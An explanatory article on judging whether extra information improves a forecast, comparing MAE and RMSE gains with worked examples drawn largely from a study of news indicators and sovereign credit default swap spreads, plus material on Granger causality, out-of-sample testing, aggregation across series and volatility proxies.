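# Measuring what extra information adds to a forecast: relative improvement in MAE and RMSE

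## What does it mean to test whether extra information improves a forecast?

To test whether extra information improves a forecast, forecasters usually predict the same outcomes twice, once from the existing data and once from the existing data plus the new source, and compare the sizes of the errors. Economists, epidemiologists and meteorologists all work this way. They mostly report the result as a percentage reduction in the mean absolute error (MAE) or the root mean squared error (RMSE).

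An analyst who forecasts a country's borrowing risk might already follow market prices such as US bond yields and an index of expected stock market volatility, and wonder whether measures of how much newspapers write about war, tariffs or unrest would improve the forecast. A common gauge of that risk is the price of a sovereign credit default swap, a contract that compensates the buyer if the government defaults. The price is an annual premium, or spread, set as a percentage of the insured sum and quoted in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In *Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Sovereign Risk*, Ortiz, Rodrigo and Saborido (2025) test whether news measures help, using data from 42 countries to compare two market series with the same two series plus six news indicators.

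### The two models and their errors

The target is the quantity to forecast, here the spread. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches, say one week. The information set is everything the forecaster may use when making the forecast, so it includes today's bond yield but not tomorrow's. Two information sets are nested when one contains all of the other, as when one consists of market prices and the other of market prices plus news. The baseline model uses only the smaller set, and the augmented model uses the larger one.

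In the simplest case both models are straight-line equations. Write m for a market price and n for a news indicator, both as they stand this week:

baseline forecast of next week's spread = a + b·m

augmented forecast of next week's spread = a + b·m + c·n

When c is zero, the augmented equation becomes the baseline. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, describe this relationship by saying that the larger model nests the smaller. More complex methods, such as averages over many decision trees, have no single coefficient to set to zero. An analyst can still run them with and without the news columns, and the larger information set still contains the smaller one.

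Each forecast leaves an error, the outcome minus the forecast. With n errors e₁ to eₙ (n now being a count), the two standard summaries are:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

Here are five made-up weeks, in basis points:

| Week | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 120 | +2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 121 | 117 | −4 | 4 | 16 |
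| 3 | 118 | 119 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 120 | 117 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 118 | 128 | +10 | 10 | 100 |
| Sum | | | +6 | 20 | 130 |

The MAE is 20/5 = 4 basis points. The mean squared error (MSE) is 130/5 = 26, and its square root, the RMSE, is about 5.1 basis points. A plain average of the errors would be only 1.2 basis points, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The MAE and RMSE avoid this by removing the sign. The RMSE is never lower than the MAE, and it is higher here because the fifth week accounts for half of the total absolute error but 77 per cent of the total squared error.

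### Causality as better prediction

The reasoning behind the with-and-without comparison has a fairly definite origin in econometrics. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, took up a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and defined causality through prediction. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous period, and let U − Y be the same information without the series Y. Then Y causes X if

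σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y)

where σ² is the variance of the error that the best possible forecast of X would make from the information after the bar. In words, Y causes X if leaving Y out makes the best forecast of X worse.

Nobody has U, the set of all available information, and Granger called its use the one completely unreal aspect of the definition. In practice, the researcher replaces U with a chosen list of series. If the list contains only X and Y, the researcher forecasts X from its own past, then from the past of both series, and compares the error variances. The two information sets are nested because the second contains the first.

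The result of the workable version depends on which variables are on the list. Suppose a fall in the oil price makes newspaper coverage in an oil-exporting country more worried this week and raises the spread next week. If the baseline omits the oil price, the news indicator will seem to cause the spread, but it may no longer seem to once the baseline includes it. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in their memoir of Granger, *Clive William John Granger*, note more generally that adding variables can reverse a finding in either direction.

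"Causality" in this literature therefore means only predictive content. If reports of a border dispute help predict the spread, they "Granger-cause" it. This is true even if the dispute moves both and the reports appear before traders have finished reacting, in which case banning the reports would not make the country's debt safer.

### Why a better fit to past data is not enough

Granger's definition is about forecasts, but many researchers who adopted it tested it by how well models fitted data they already had. According to Hendry and Teräsvirta, this disappointed Granger, who had intended an out-of-sample test, which evaluates forecasts on outcomes the researcher did not use to fit the model.

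The trouble with fit is that the larger model wins automatically. Least squares, the standard way to fit such equations, sets the coefficients at whatever values make the sum of squared errors over the sample as small as possible. One option for the augmented model is always c = 0, which reproduces the baseline exactly. Its smallest sum of squared errors therefore cannot exceed the baseline's, and it will be lower unless the news series has a correlation of exactly zero with the baseline's errors in that sample, which practically never happens with real data. (The guarantee covers squared errors. The MAE of a least-squares fit can go up, though it usually comes down as well.)

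Even random numbers can lower a model's error on the data used to fit it. Suppose an analyst has 60 weeks of data and a baseline with two coefficients, and adds 20 columns of random numbers. Under textbook assumptions (independent errors of constant variance), the expected sum of squared errors is proportional to the number of observations minus the number of coefficients, so it falls from 58 units to 38. The RMSE over those 60 weeks falls by about 19 per cent, although the added columns contain no information about next week.

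Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, moved the comparison to data not used to fit the models. They wanted to know whether advertising in the United States drives consumer spending or the reverse. Of their 80 quarters of data, from 1956 to 1975, they used the first 60 to build their models and the last 20 to test them. One trial model added advertising from three, four and five quarters earlier to a model of spending on goods. Over the first 60 quarters, this cut the error variance by 13 per cent, from 245 to 213 (in millionths, since the data were logarithms). Over the last 20, the mean squared error rose by 11 per cent, from 261 to 290, so judging the model by its fit alone would have meant keeping one that made the forecasts worse.

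In their final models, past advertising lowered the out-of-sample MSE for consumption by 5.1 per cent, which they did not regard as a real improvement. Past consumption lowered the MSE for advertising by 26 per cent. They concluded that consumption causes advertising, in Granger's sense, but called the evidence "hardly overwhelming".

Two of Ashley and colleagues' arguments for testing out of sample are still convincing. First, a better fit within the sample shows only that someone who had known the relation at the start of the period could have forecast better during it, and no forecaster knew it then. Second, a researcher who tries many versions of a model has already used much of the information in the sample, so the same sample is a poor test of the version chosen. Ashley and colleagues also made a smaller change, replacing the variance of the errors with their mean square (MSE). The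 MSE is surely the better measure for a forecaster, because it equals the variance plus the square of the average error. A forecast that is always ten points too low therefore has an error variance of zero but an MSE of 100.

Some econometricians think the distrust of in-sample evidence has gone too far. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, show that in-sample and out-of-sample tests are equally reliable when a series has no predictive content, provided the researcher uses the right critical values (the thresholds a result must pass to count as more than chance). This supports the use of in-sample significance tests, which allow for the improvement in fit that useless predictors produce. It does not justify comparing raw in-sample fit, and a significance test does not measure how large the forecast errors would have been.

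### Expanding and rolling windows

An out-of-sample test replays history. Suppose the analyst has 100 weeks of data and wants one-week-ahead forecasts.

1. Fit both models to weeks 1 to 60.
2. Forecast week 61 with each model, using only what was available at the end of week 60.
3. Compare both forecasts with the outcome of week 61 and record the two errors.
4. Move forward one week and fit both models again. With an expanding window, use weeks 1 to 61. With a rolling window, drop the oldest week and use weeks 2 to 61.
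5. Forecast week 62, record the errors, and carry on to week 100.

This gives 40 errors for each model, from which the analyst computes each model's MAE and RMSE. Both models must forecast the same target for the same weeks, using the same window, or the comparison will mix the effect of the news with the effects of other differences. Longer horizons require a little more care in matching predictors to outcomes. A four-week-ahead forecast made at the end of week 60 is for week 64, but the last outcome available for fitting is from week 60, which the analyst pairs with the predictors from week 56.

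Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, call the expanding scheme "recursive". Alongside it and the rolling scheme, they list a "fixed" scheme, which fits the model once, at the first forecast date, and never refits it. Ashley and colleagues used the fixed scheme in 1980, noting that the alternative of refitting every quarter would cost more.

The choice between expanding and rolling windows depends on how stable the relation is. An expanding window keeps all the data, so the coefficients become more stable as the sample grows. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, reports that most practitioners prefer expanding windows, especially for short series. Ortiz and colleagues use one for sovereign risk. A rolling window suits a relation that changes over time because it drops weeks from an earlier regime, but it uses fewer observations, so the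 coefficients are noisier.

There is also no agreed rule for where the test period should start. Starting it later gives the models more data to learn from but leaves fewer errors to judge them by. In hindsight, Ashley and colleagues thought 20 test quarters were too few and said they would probably divide the data more evenly another time.

### Three questions behind one percentage

Suppose the augmented model's MAE is 8 per cent lower at the end of the replay. Readers tend to take that number as the answer to three questions, but the answers may differ.

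**Does the source contain new information?** Granger's question, applied here, is whether someone who knew the true relation between news and spreads would forecast better with the news than without it. Clark and McCracken use the term "population-level predictive ability" for the accuracy that the models would have with unlimited data for estimating their coefficients.

**Does this model forecast better with the news?** A real model has 60 or 100 weeks to learn from, and noise in the estimate of c can reduce accuracy by more than the news improves it. Clark and McCracken point out that a population-level test may therefore favour the larger model even though the smaller one had the lower MSE in the sample. The form of the model matters too. If news moves the spread only in countries that are deep in debt, a linear equation will miss most of the effect, while a more flexible model may capture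 it. The 8 per cent is a direct measurement of accuracy for one model and one target over 40 particular weeks. Anything it implies about the news itself is an inference, and luck or a poor baseline can produce the same figure.

A forecast can become more accurate without becoming more useful. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, an essay on weather forecasting, separates a forecast's quality, which is how closely it matches what happens, from its value, which is the benefit people get by using it to make decisions. MAE and RMSE measure quality. Suppose a government debt office postpones a bond sale whenever it expects the spread to exceed 200 basis points. While the spread is near 120, a news feed that cuts the MAE from 4 basis points to 3.7 won't change the office's decisions, so the office would be paying for information it doesn't need. If the spread is at 199, the same improvement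 might determine whether the sale goes ahead.

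## How are the level difference and the percentage gain calculated?

The level difference is the augmented model's error minus the baseline model's, in the units of the target, so a negative number means the extra information helped. The percentage gain is the reduction in error as a percentage of the baseline model's error. The study of sovereign risk by Ortiz and colleagues is a convenient example because it reports both measures for fifteen kinds of model.

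### The sovereign-risk comparison

The data are daily and run from January 2018 to July 2025. The target for each of the 42 countries is the spread on a five-year credit default swap, the most widely traded maturity. At a spread of 120 basis points, a buyer pays $120,000 a year to insure $10 million of the government's debt.

The two market series, the VIX volatility index and the yield on two-year US government bonds, are the same for every country. Ortiz and colleagues built the six news indicators separately for each country from local-language news in GDELT, an open database of media coverage in more than 100 languages. Two of the indicators, for economic policy uncertainty and trade policy uncertainty, measure the share of a day's articles that contain certain keywords. The other four, for geopolitical risk, domestic political tensions, the economy and interest rates, combine the amount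 of coverage with its tone.

Before fitting any model, Ortiz and colleagues replace each daily value with a weighted average of the latest 28 days, with about 69 per cent of the weight on the latest week. They then standardise each series by subtracting the country's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The models therefore forecast the next day's value of a smoothed, standardised spread, and their errors are in standard deviations, not basis points. Because smoothed values a few days apart share much of the same raw data, Ortiz and colleagues leave a 28-day gap between the fitting and testing data.

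Each model class runs twice, once on each information set, with an expanding window and a test period from February 2021 to July 2025. The errors from all countries and dates go into a single RMSE and a single MAE. Here are seven of the fifteen results:

| Model | RMSE, markets | RMSE, markets + news | Level difference | Change | MAE, markets | MAE, markets + news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
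| Extremely randomised trees | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.18 | −18.5% | 0.74 | 0.60 | −19.0% |
| Bagging | 1.03 | 0.84 | −0.19 | −18.3% | 0.83 | 0.67 | −20.1% |
| Gradient boosting | 1.00 | 0.85 | −0.14 | −14.2% | 0.81 | 0.67 | −17.9% |
| Shallow neural network | 1.05 | 0.97 | −0.09 | −8.3% | 0.84 | 0.77 | −8.8% |
| Linear regression | 1.09 | 1.03 | −0.06 | −5.7% | 0.92 | 0.86 | −6.4% |
| Factor model | 0.92 | 0.88 | −0.04 | −4.4% | 0.75 | 0.72 | −3.6% |
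| Quantile regression | 0.93 | 0.90 | −0.03 | −3.7% | 0.77 | 0.74 | −4.5% |

The first three models combine many decision trees, which can capture thresholds and interactions between predictors. The last three are linear. A factor model condenses the predictors into a few common factors, and quantile regression predicts a quantile of the outcome, such as the median, instead of the mean.

News lowered both metrics for all fifteen models. In their text, Ortiz and colleagues put the RMSE gains at 15–19 per cent for nonlinear models and 5–9 per cent for linear ones. The gains in their table vary more, from 8.3 to 18.5 per cent for the eight nonlinear models, four of which gained less than 15 per cent, and from 3.7 to 8.8 per cent for the seven linear models. Ortiz and colleagues also write that the gains rise steadily with the flexibility of the model. That is not quite right, since the shallow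 neural network gained slightly less than the best of the linear models. Their main point still holds, because news reduced RMSE by at least 13.6 per cent for every tree-based model and by less than 9 per cent for every linear one.

### Four ways to write the same change

Let E₀ be the baseline model's error (either its MAE or its RMSE) and E₁ the augmented model's.

level difference = E₁ − E₀

percentage gain = 100 × (E₀ − E₁) / E₀

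error ratio = E₁ / E₀

log ratio = ln(E₁ / E₀)

For the RMSE of the extremely randomised trees, the level difference is 0.80 − 0.98 = −0.18, the percentage gain is 18.4 per cent, the error ratio is 0.816 and the log ratio is −0.203. A percentage gain is positive when the error falls, whereas the percentage changes that Ortiz and colleagues report are negative.

The percentage depends on which error is in the denominator. Going from 0.98 to 0.80 is a fall of 18 per cent, but going from 0.80 to 0.98 is a rise of 22.5 per cent. A researcher who starts with the full model and removes the news could report a bigger number than one who starts with market data and adds the news, even though the forecasts are the same. The log ratio is the same size in both directions, −0.203 one way and +0.203 the other. Log ratios also add across successive changes. If one new source cuts the error by 10 per cent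 and a second cuts the remaining error by another 10 per cent, the total gain is 19 per cent rather than 20, but the two log ratios of −0.105 sum to the correct total of −0.211. For small changes, the log ratio is close to the percentage gain with the sign reversed, so the choice between them matters little.

A large gain may also reflect a high starting point. Bagging and extremely randomised trees have almost the same percentage gain on RMSE, yet bagging ends at 0.84 and the other at 0.80. The factor model gained only 4.4 per cent, but without news it had the lowest RMSE of all fifteen. An analyst who could choose the best model for each information set would go from the factor model's 0.92 to the trees' 0.80, a gain of 13 per cent instead of 18.5. (That choice uses hindsight on both sides, and whether two market series are a strong baseline at all is a separate matter.)

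Rounding explains the small mismatches between the printed errors and the printed gains. The error for gradient boosting falls from 1.00 to 0.85, a difference of 0.15, but the table gives 0.14 because Ortiz and colleagues calculated the difference before rounding. Rounding hardly affects the large gains but matters more for quantile regression, where errors of 0.93 and 0.90 imply a gain of 3.2 per cent and the published figure is 3.7. Errors that round to 0.93 and 0.90 are compatible with any gain from about 2.2 to 4.3 per cent, so two decimal places aren't enough to recalculate a gain of that size.

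### Converting to MSE, skill scores and R²

Some studies report the MSE instead of its square root, and their gains look nearly twice as large. If the RMSE falls by a fraction g, the new RMSE is (1 − g) times the old one, and the new MSE is (1 − g)² times the old one. Hence:

MSE gain = 1 − (1 − g)²

An RMSE gain of 18.5 per cent is an MSE gain of about 34 per cent, and linear regression's RMSE gain of 5.7 per cent is an MSE gain of about 11 per cent. Conversely, an MSE gain of G is an RMSE gain of 1 − √(1 − G). Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee found that using past consumption to forecast advertising reduced the MSE by 26 per cent, which is a 14 per cent reduction in RMSE. No such formula links the MAE to the RMSE, because their relation depends on how the errors are distributed.

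Weather forecasters usually express improvement as a skill score:

skill score = 1 − E(model) / E(reference)

A perfect forecast has a score of 1, a forecast no better than the reference has a score of 0, and there is no lower limit. When the reference is the baseline model, the skill score is simply the percentage gain divided by 100. Often the reference is something else. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for time series models, it is the persistence forecast, which repeats the latest known value. The models with and without the new information then each have a score against this third forecast, and subtracting one score from the other does not give the percentage gain. If S₀ and S₁ are the scores of the baseline and augmented models,

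gain = (S₁ − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

Suppose news raises the score from 0.20 to 0.30. The error falls from 80 to 70 per cent of the reference's error, so the percentage gain is 10/80, or 12.5 per cent. Neither the 10-point difference nor the 50 per cent increase in the score is the percentage gain.

Out-of-sample R² is a skill score too. It uses the MSE, and its usual reference is a forecast that always equals the mean of past outcomes:

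out-of-sample R² = 1 − MSE(model) / MSE(mean)

The formula for converting skill scores therefore applies to R² and gives the percentage reduction in MSE. This conversion is helpful when R² values are small, as they often are for financial returns. If extra information raises R² from 0.02 to 0.05, the MSE falls by 3.1 per cent and the RMSE by 1.5 per cent, though the same change could also be described as more than doubling predictability.

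The mean used as the reference for R² can be the average of outcomes up to the forecast date, which a forecaster could have known, or the average of the test outcomes, which nobody could have known at the time. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, describes a related metric, the root relative squared error, that uses the test mean. Subtracting the square of this metric from 1 gives the corresponding R². The test mean is harder to beat than any other constant because it has the lowest MSE on the test outcomes. Other researchers put the baseline model's MSE in the denominator and still call the result an out-of-sample R², although it is then the same as the MSE gain.

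### What a level difference means

The −0.18 for the extremely randomised trees is 0.18 of a standard deviation of a country's own smoothed spread. Where that standard deviation is 20 basis points, it would be an improvement of 3.6 basis points. Where it is 200, it would be 36. The percentage gain is the same in both cases because the standard deviation cancels when one error is divided by the other. (Any actual country may have gained more or less than the pooled figure.)

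Standardising gives the scale a rough reference point. If Ortiz and colleagues took each country's mean and standard deviation over the whole sample, as their description suggests, then always forecasting zero, the country's average, would give an RMSE of exactly 1 over that sample and probably near 1 over the test period. On this reading, the extremely randomised trees went from barely beating the average, with an R² of about 0.04, to an R² of about 0.36. Linear regression's RMSE fell from 1.09 to 1.03, which was still no better than forecasting the average, so its 5.7 per cent gain looks less impressive. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the average includes data from after the forecast dates.

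For a target in natural units, the level difference is often more informative than the percentage gain. Cutting an MAE from 0.2 to 0.1 basis points is a 50 per cent gain that few users of the forecast would notice. Cutting it from 40 to 36 is a gain of only 10 per cent, but 4 basis points on $1 billion of debt is $400,000 a year. Percentages can also mislead when comparing calm and turbulent periods. Suppose adding news to a forecast reduces the MAE from 2 to 1.6 basis points in a quiet year and from 20 to 18 in a crisis. The reduction is five times as large in the crisis, even though the percentage gain is half as large. Percentages are more useful for comparing targets in different units, such as a spread and an inflation rate, because the level differences have no common scale.

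### Combining several series

An analyst with results for many countries usually wants one overall figure, and the way of combining them can change it a great deal. Take two series with the same number of forecasts each:

| | Baseline error | Augmented error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| Series B | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Pooled errors | 5.5 | 4.75 | 13.6% |
| Average of the two gains | | | 30% |
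| Geometric mean of the ratios | | | 32.9% |

Pooling averages the errors before calculating the gain, so series A, with ten times the error of series B, gets ten times the weight. Averaging the two percentage gains gives them equal weight. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the error ratios, √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671, which is a gain of 32.9 per cent.

These figures apply if the errors are MAEs. If they are RMSEs, they must be squared before pooling, which gives series A even more weight and lowers the pooled gain to 10.3 per cent.

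Pooling makes sense when the errors are in the same units and their costs add up, as they might for an investor with equal positions in both series. It poorly measures how much the information improves forecasts of a typical series. Ortiz and colleagues divide each country's spread by its standard deviation before pooling, so Argentina does not dominate the total merely because its spreads move by hundreds of basis points.

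In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), Hyndman and Koehler recommend a similar kind of scaling. They divide each forecast error by the persistence forecast's MAE on the data used for fitting, then average the absolute values to get the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). Their main reason is that many of the alternatives become infinite or undefined on ordinary data, such as monthly sales with some zeros. For a single series, the scaling doesn't affect the percentage gain, because both models' errors are divided by the same number. When errors are averaged across several series, it changes the weight of each series. If the persistence forecast's MAE was 20 for series A and 1 for series B, the scaled error falls from 0.5 to 0.45 for A and from 1 to 0.5 for B, and the gain in their average is 36.7 per cent.

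Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, argue that the MASE favours the benchmark because it is in effect an arithmetic mean of error ratios. If a method halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average is 1.25, as if the method were 25 per cent worse. If the method becomes the benchmark, the ratios are 2 and 0.5 and still average 1.25, so each forecast appears worse than the other. Averaging percentage gains has the same flaw, because a gain cannot exceed 100 per cent but a loss can. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, whichever forecast is the benchmark.

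Davydenko and Fildes therefore recommend a geometric mean in which each series has a weight equal to its number of forecasts. With rᵢ as the ratio of the two MAEs for series i, and nᵢ as the number of forecasts,

average relative MAE = exp[(n₁ ln r₁ + n₂ ln r₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)]

This is the weighted average of the log ratios, converted back into a ratio. Subtracting it from 1 gives the average percentage gain. They suggest leaving out the top and bottom 5 per cent of series as a precaution, and they found that the measure is slightly biased when a series has four or fewer forecasts.

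Davydenko and Fildes's own data show how much the choice of measure can matter. A European maker of household products forecast the monthly demand for 412 products with statistical software, and its staff then adjusted 4,779 of the forecasts where they thought they knew something the software did not. Comparing the forecasts with and without the adjustments measures what the staff's knowledge added. By the average relative MAE, the adjustments reduced the error by 10 per cent. The MASE fell from 0.96 to 0.90, or about 6 per cent. But the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the actual demand and which Davydenko and Fildes describe as the most popular measure in practice, rose from 47.9 to 56.9 per cent. The worst upward adjustments tended to coincide with low demand, and dividing by a small number made those errors enormous, so the rise is not evidence that the staff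 knew nothing useful.

The geometric mean has since become common. *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* (2021) applies it to both MAE and MSE ratios over 525 series. A practical benefit is that RMSE gains can still be converted to MSE gains after averaging. In the two-series example, a 32.9 per cent gain in RMSE becomes a 55 per cent gain in MSE, whether one squares the ratios before or after averaging them. With arithmetic means, the order changes the result.

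The weakness of the geometric mean is that one excellent result can outweigh many bad ones, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* points out. If news cuts the error on one series by 99 per cent and raises it by 50 per cent on nine others, the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.91, which looks like a gain of 9 per cent. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) limit this effect in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, by treating any ratio below 0.01 as 0.01 and any above 100 as 100. That would not change this example, where the lowest ratio is exactly 0.01. They also report a win rate, the share of tasks on which one model has a lower error than another, which would be 10 per cent here. A win rate can't replace the percentage gain, because it counts a tiny improvement as much as a huge one, but it is easy to calculate, and a reader who saw both numbers would know to ask for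 the results for each series.

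## Why can MAE and RMSE disagree about the same information?

MAE and RMSE can disagree when added information makes some errors larger and others smaller, because RMSE squares the errors, which gives the largest ones far more weight. Suppose an analyst tests a news feed over ten days. Without the news, the forecast misses by 1 basis point on nine days and by 10 on the tenth. With the news, it misses by 1.5 on the same nine days and by 6 on the tenth.

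| | Baseline | With news | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on each of nine days | 1 | 1.5 | |
| Error on the tenth day | 10 | 6 | |
| MAE | 1.90 | 1.95 | −2.6% |
| RMSE | 3.30 | 2.37 | 28% |

Total absolute error rises by 4.5 basis points over the nine ordinary days and falls by only 4 on the tenth, so the MAE goes up. Total squared error rises by 11.25 over the nine days and falls by 64 on the tenth, so the RMSE goes down. Such a clear conflict is unusual. In Ortiz and colleagues' sovereign-risk study, the two metrics always moved in the same direction.

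### The median and the mean

The metrics also differ in which forecast they favour. Let Y be an uncertain outcome and x the forecast. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

expected squared error = variance of Y + (mean of Y − x)²

The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best choice of x for squared error is the mean. Raising the forecast by a tiny amount increases the absolute error by that amount if the outcome is below the forecast, and reduces it by that amount if the outcome is above. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected absolute error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above the forecast than below it, which is the case until the forecast reaches the median.

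If a distribution is symmetric, its mean and median are equal. The distributions of volatility and credit spreads are not symmetric, because both are moderate most of the time and occasionally very high. If a spread has a 90 per cent chance of being 100 basis points and a 10 per cent chance of being 300, its median is 100 and its mean is 120. Always forecasting 100 gives an expected MAE of 20 and an RMSE of 63. Always forecasting 120 gives an MAE of 36 and an RMSE of 60.

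Suppose the forecaster also sees the news. In one week out of five the news is worrying, and the probability of a 300-point spread is 30 per cent. In the other weeks that probability is 5 per cent. The mean is 160 after worrying news and 110 otherwise, and forecasting these means lowers the RMSE from 60 to 56.6, a gain of 5.7 per cent. The median is 100 in both cases, so the lowest expected MAE is still 20, even though a sixfold difference in the risk of a crisis is surely worth knowing about.

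Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives a more realistic example that simulates 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the data and always forecasts the true mean, while the "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. The statistician's RMSE is 18 per cent lower than the pessimist's (2.25 against 2.76), but the pessimist's MAE is slightly lower (0.96 against 0.97). If the statistician knows that absolute error is the criterion and forecasts the median instead, the MAE falls to 0.86. The first MAE comparison did not show the value of the statistician's knowledge because MAE is the wrong metric for a forecast of the mean.

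### Training on one loss and judging by another

Analysts can easily create the same mismatch by accident. Least squares and the default settings of most tree-based software minimise squared error, so the resulting models estimate the mean. An analyst who compares these models by MAE may reach the wrong conclusion about the extra information.

Suppose a spread stays unchanged in 90 per cent of weeks and jumps by 10 basis points in the rest, up or down with equal probability. The news indicates which direction a jump would take, but not whether one will happen. Without the news, the mean forecast is no change, with an MAE of 1 basis point and an RMSE of 3.16. With it, the mean forecast is +1 or −1. The RMSE falls by 5 per cent, to 3.00, but the MAE rises by 80 per cent, to 1.8, because the forecast is now off by 1 basis point in every week without a jump. Models trained on absolute error would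 forecast no change with or without the news, so their MAE would stay at 1.

A mismatch between the training loss and the metric can also produce a gain. In the earlier example of worrying news, two models trained on squared error would have MAEs of 36 without the news and 32 with it, an 11 per cent improvement. Yet always forecasting 100, without using the news, would give an MAE of 20. The remedy is to fit each model twice, once to minimise squared error and once to minimise absolute error, and to calculate RMSE from the first version and MAE from the second.

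For symmetric targets, Patton (2019) proves in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that the MSE and MAE rank two forecasts the same way in the long run if the information sets are nested, both models have the correct form and their coefficients contain no estimation error. A with-and-without test uses nested information sets by design, but it rarely meets the other two conditions. If the metrics conflict on a symmetric target, the likely causes are therefore a model with the wrong form, noisy coefficients or too short a test period.

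### Gains that rest on a few days

News that helps mainly in crises will tend to lower the RMSE by more than the MAE. An artificial target from the same paper by Patton illustrates this. The outcome is the sum of an everyday part, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a crisis part, which is −5 on 5 per cent of days and otherwise zero, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knows the everyday part in advance and another knows the crisis part. Compared with a baseline forecaster who knows neither, and with everyone forecasting the mean, the expected gains work out as follows:

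| Added information | MAE gain | RMSE gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday part | 25% | 17% |
| Crisis part | 14% | 21% |

An analyst who could buy only one of these sources would choose the first if judging by MAE and the second if judging by RMSE. For the crisis signal, 95 per cent of the reduction in squared error comes from the 5 per cent of days with a crisis. A 40-day test would contain two crisis days on average, with a 13 per cent chance of containing none.

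A simple check is to recalculate both metrics without the days that have the largest errors. In the ten-day example, leaving out the tenth day turns an RMSE gain of 28 per cent into a loss of 50 per cent. The analyst has to leave out the same days for both models, and should choose them by the larger of the two models' errors on each day. Choosing by the baseline's errors alone would remove the days on which the news could have improved the forecast most, and keep any on which it made the forecast much worse.

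Plotting the daily loss differences (the baseline's loss minus the augmented model's) gives more detail, especially as a running total. The total climbs fairly steadily if the gain is spread over the test period, but has a single large step if the gain comes from one event. For squared errors in the ten-day example, it falls by 1.25 a day for nine days and then jumps by 64.

A gain that fails this check can still be real. If the tenth day was a default scare, it may be the only day the analyst cares about, and deleting it permanently would make no sense. But the analyst has seen the news help in only one crisis, which isn't enough to show that it helps in crises generally.

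### When the target is itself an estimate

So far, the analyst has known the true outcome by the time they calculate the errors. But nobody can directly observe the variance of a day's return, even afterwards, so researchers compare their volatility forecasts with a proxy, such as the square of that day's return.

Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus noise that averages zero and is unrelated to both the true value and the forecasts. Then:

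measured MSE = true MSE + variance of the noise

If news cuts the true RMSE from 4 to 3, and noise in the target has a standard deviation of 4, the measured MSE falls from 32 to 25. The MSE still falls by 7, as it would without noise, but the RMSE gain shrinks from 25 to 12 per cent. A small percentage gain on a noisy target may therefore mean a much larger gain on the true target, and percentage gains from studies that use different proxies are not comparable.

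With some losses, noise can change the ranking as well as the percentage. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2007) calls a loss "robust" if its expected value ranks any two forecasts the same way whether the researcher uses the true variance or an unbiased proxy for it. The MSE is robust, but the MAE is not, because a proxy's median can differ from the true variance. When the proxy is the squared return, which is very skewed, and returns are normally distributed, the median is only 0.45 times the true variance. A forecast of 0.45 times the true variance then has the lowest expected MAE, lower than that of a forecast that is exactly right.

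This is awkward because many researchers had turned to absolute errors to stop a few extreme days from deciding their comparisons. Comparing standard deviations instead of variances doesn't solve the problem either, since the best forecast under squared error is then 0.64 times the true variance. A better proxy does help: in a simple setting without price jumps, Patton finds that the forecast with the lowest MAE is 0.99 times the true variance if the researcher estimates the day's variance from 78 five-minute returns.

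QLIKE, short for quasi-likelihood, is the other robust loss in common use. With v as the proxy and h as the forecast of the variance:

QLIKE = v/h − ln(v/h) − 1

QLIKE is zero when the forecast equals the proxy and depends only on their ratio. Forecasting 2 when the proxy is 1 gives the same loss as forecasting 200 when it is 100, whereas the squared error is 10,000 times larger in the second case. *Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information* (2024) gives the MSE's heavy penalty on forecasts made in turbulent markets as a reason to prefer QLIKE in that study. In simulations in Patton and Sheppard's *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts* (2007), QLIKE was the robust loss most likely to detect a real difference between forecasts.

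However, QLIKE penalizes a forecast more for being too low than for being too high by the same factor. The loss is 0.31 when the forecast is half the proxy and 0.19 when it is twice the proxy. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) objects that QLIKE wrongly favours forecasts that are too high. The objection is fair when comparing two flawed forecasts, but it is no reason to inflate a good one, because the expected loss is still lowest at the true variance.

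Robust losses can also rank the same forecasts differently. Patton compared two forecasts of the variance of IBM's share returns over 2,500 days: a plain 60-day average of squared returns and a weighted average that emphasises recent days. The plain average had the lower MSE, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The weighted average had the lower QLIKE, and that difference was statistically significant with proxies built from intraday prices. A robust loss can still rank forecasts wrongly in a limited sample. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) shows that a large enough error in the proxy can reverse the ranking under either loss.

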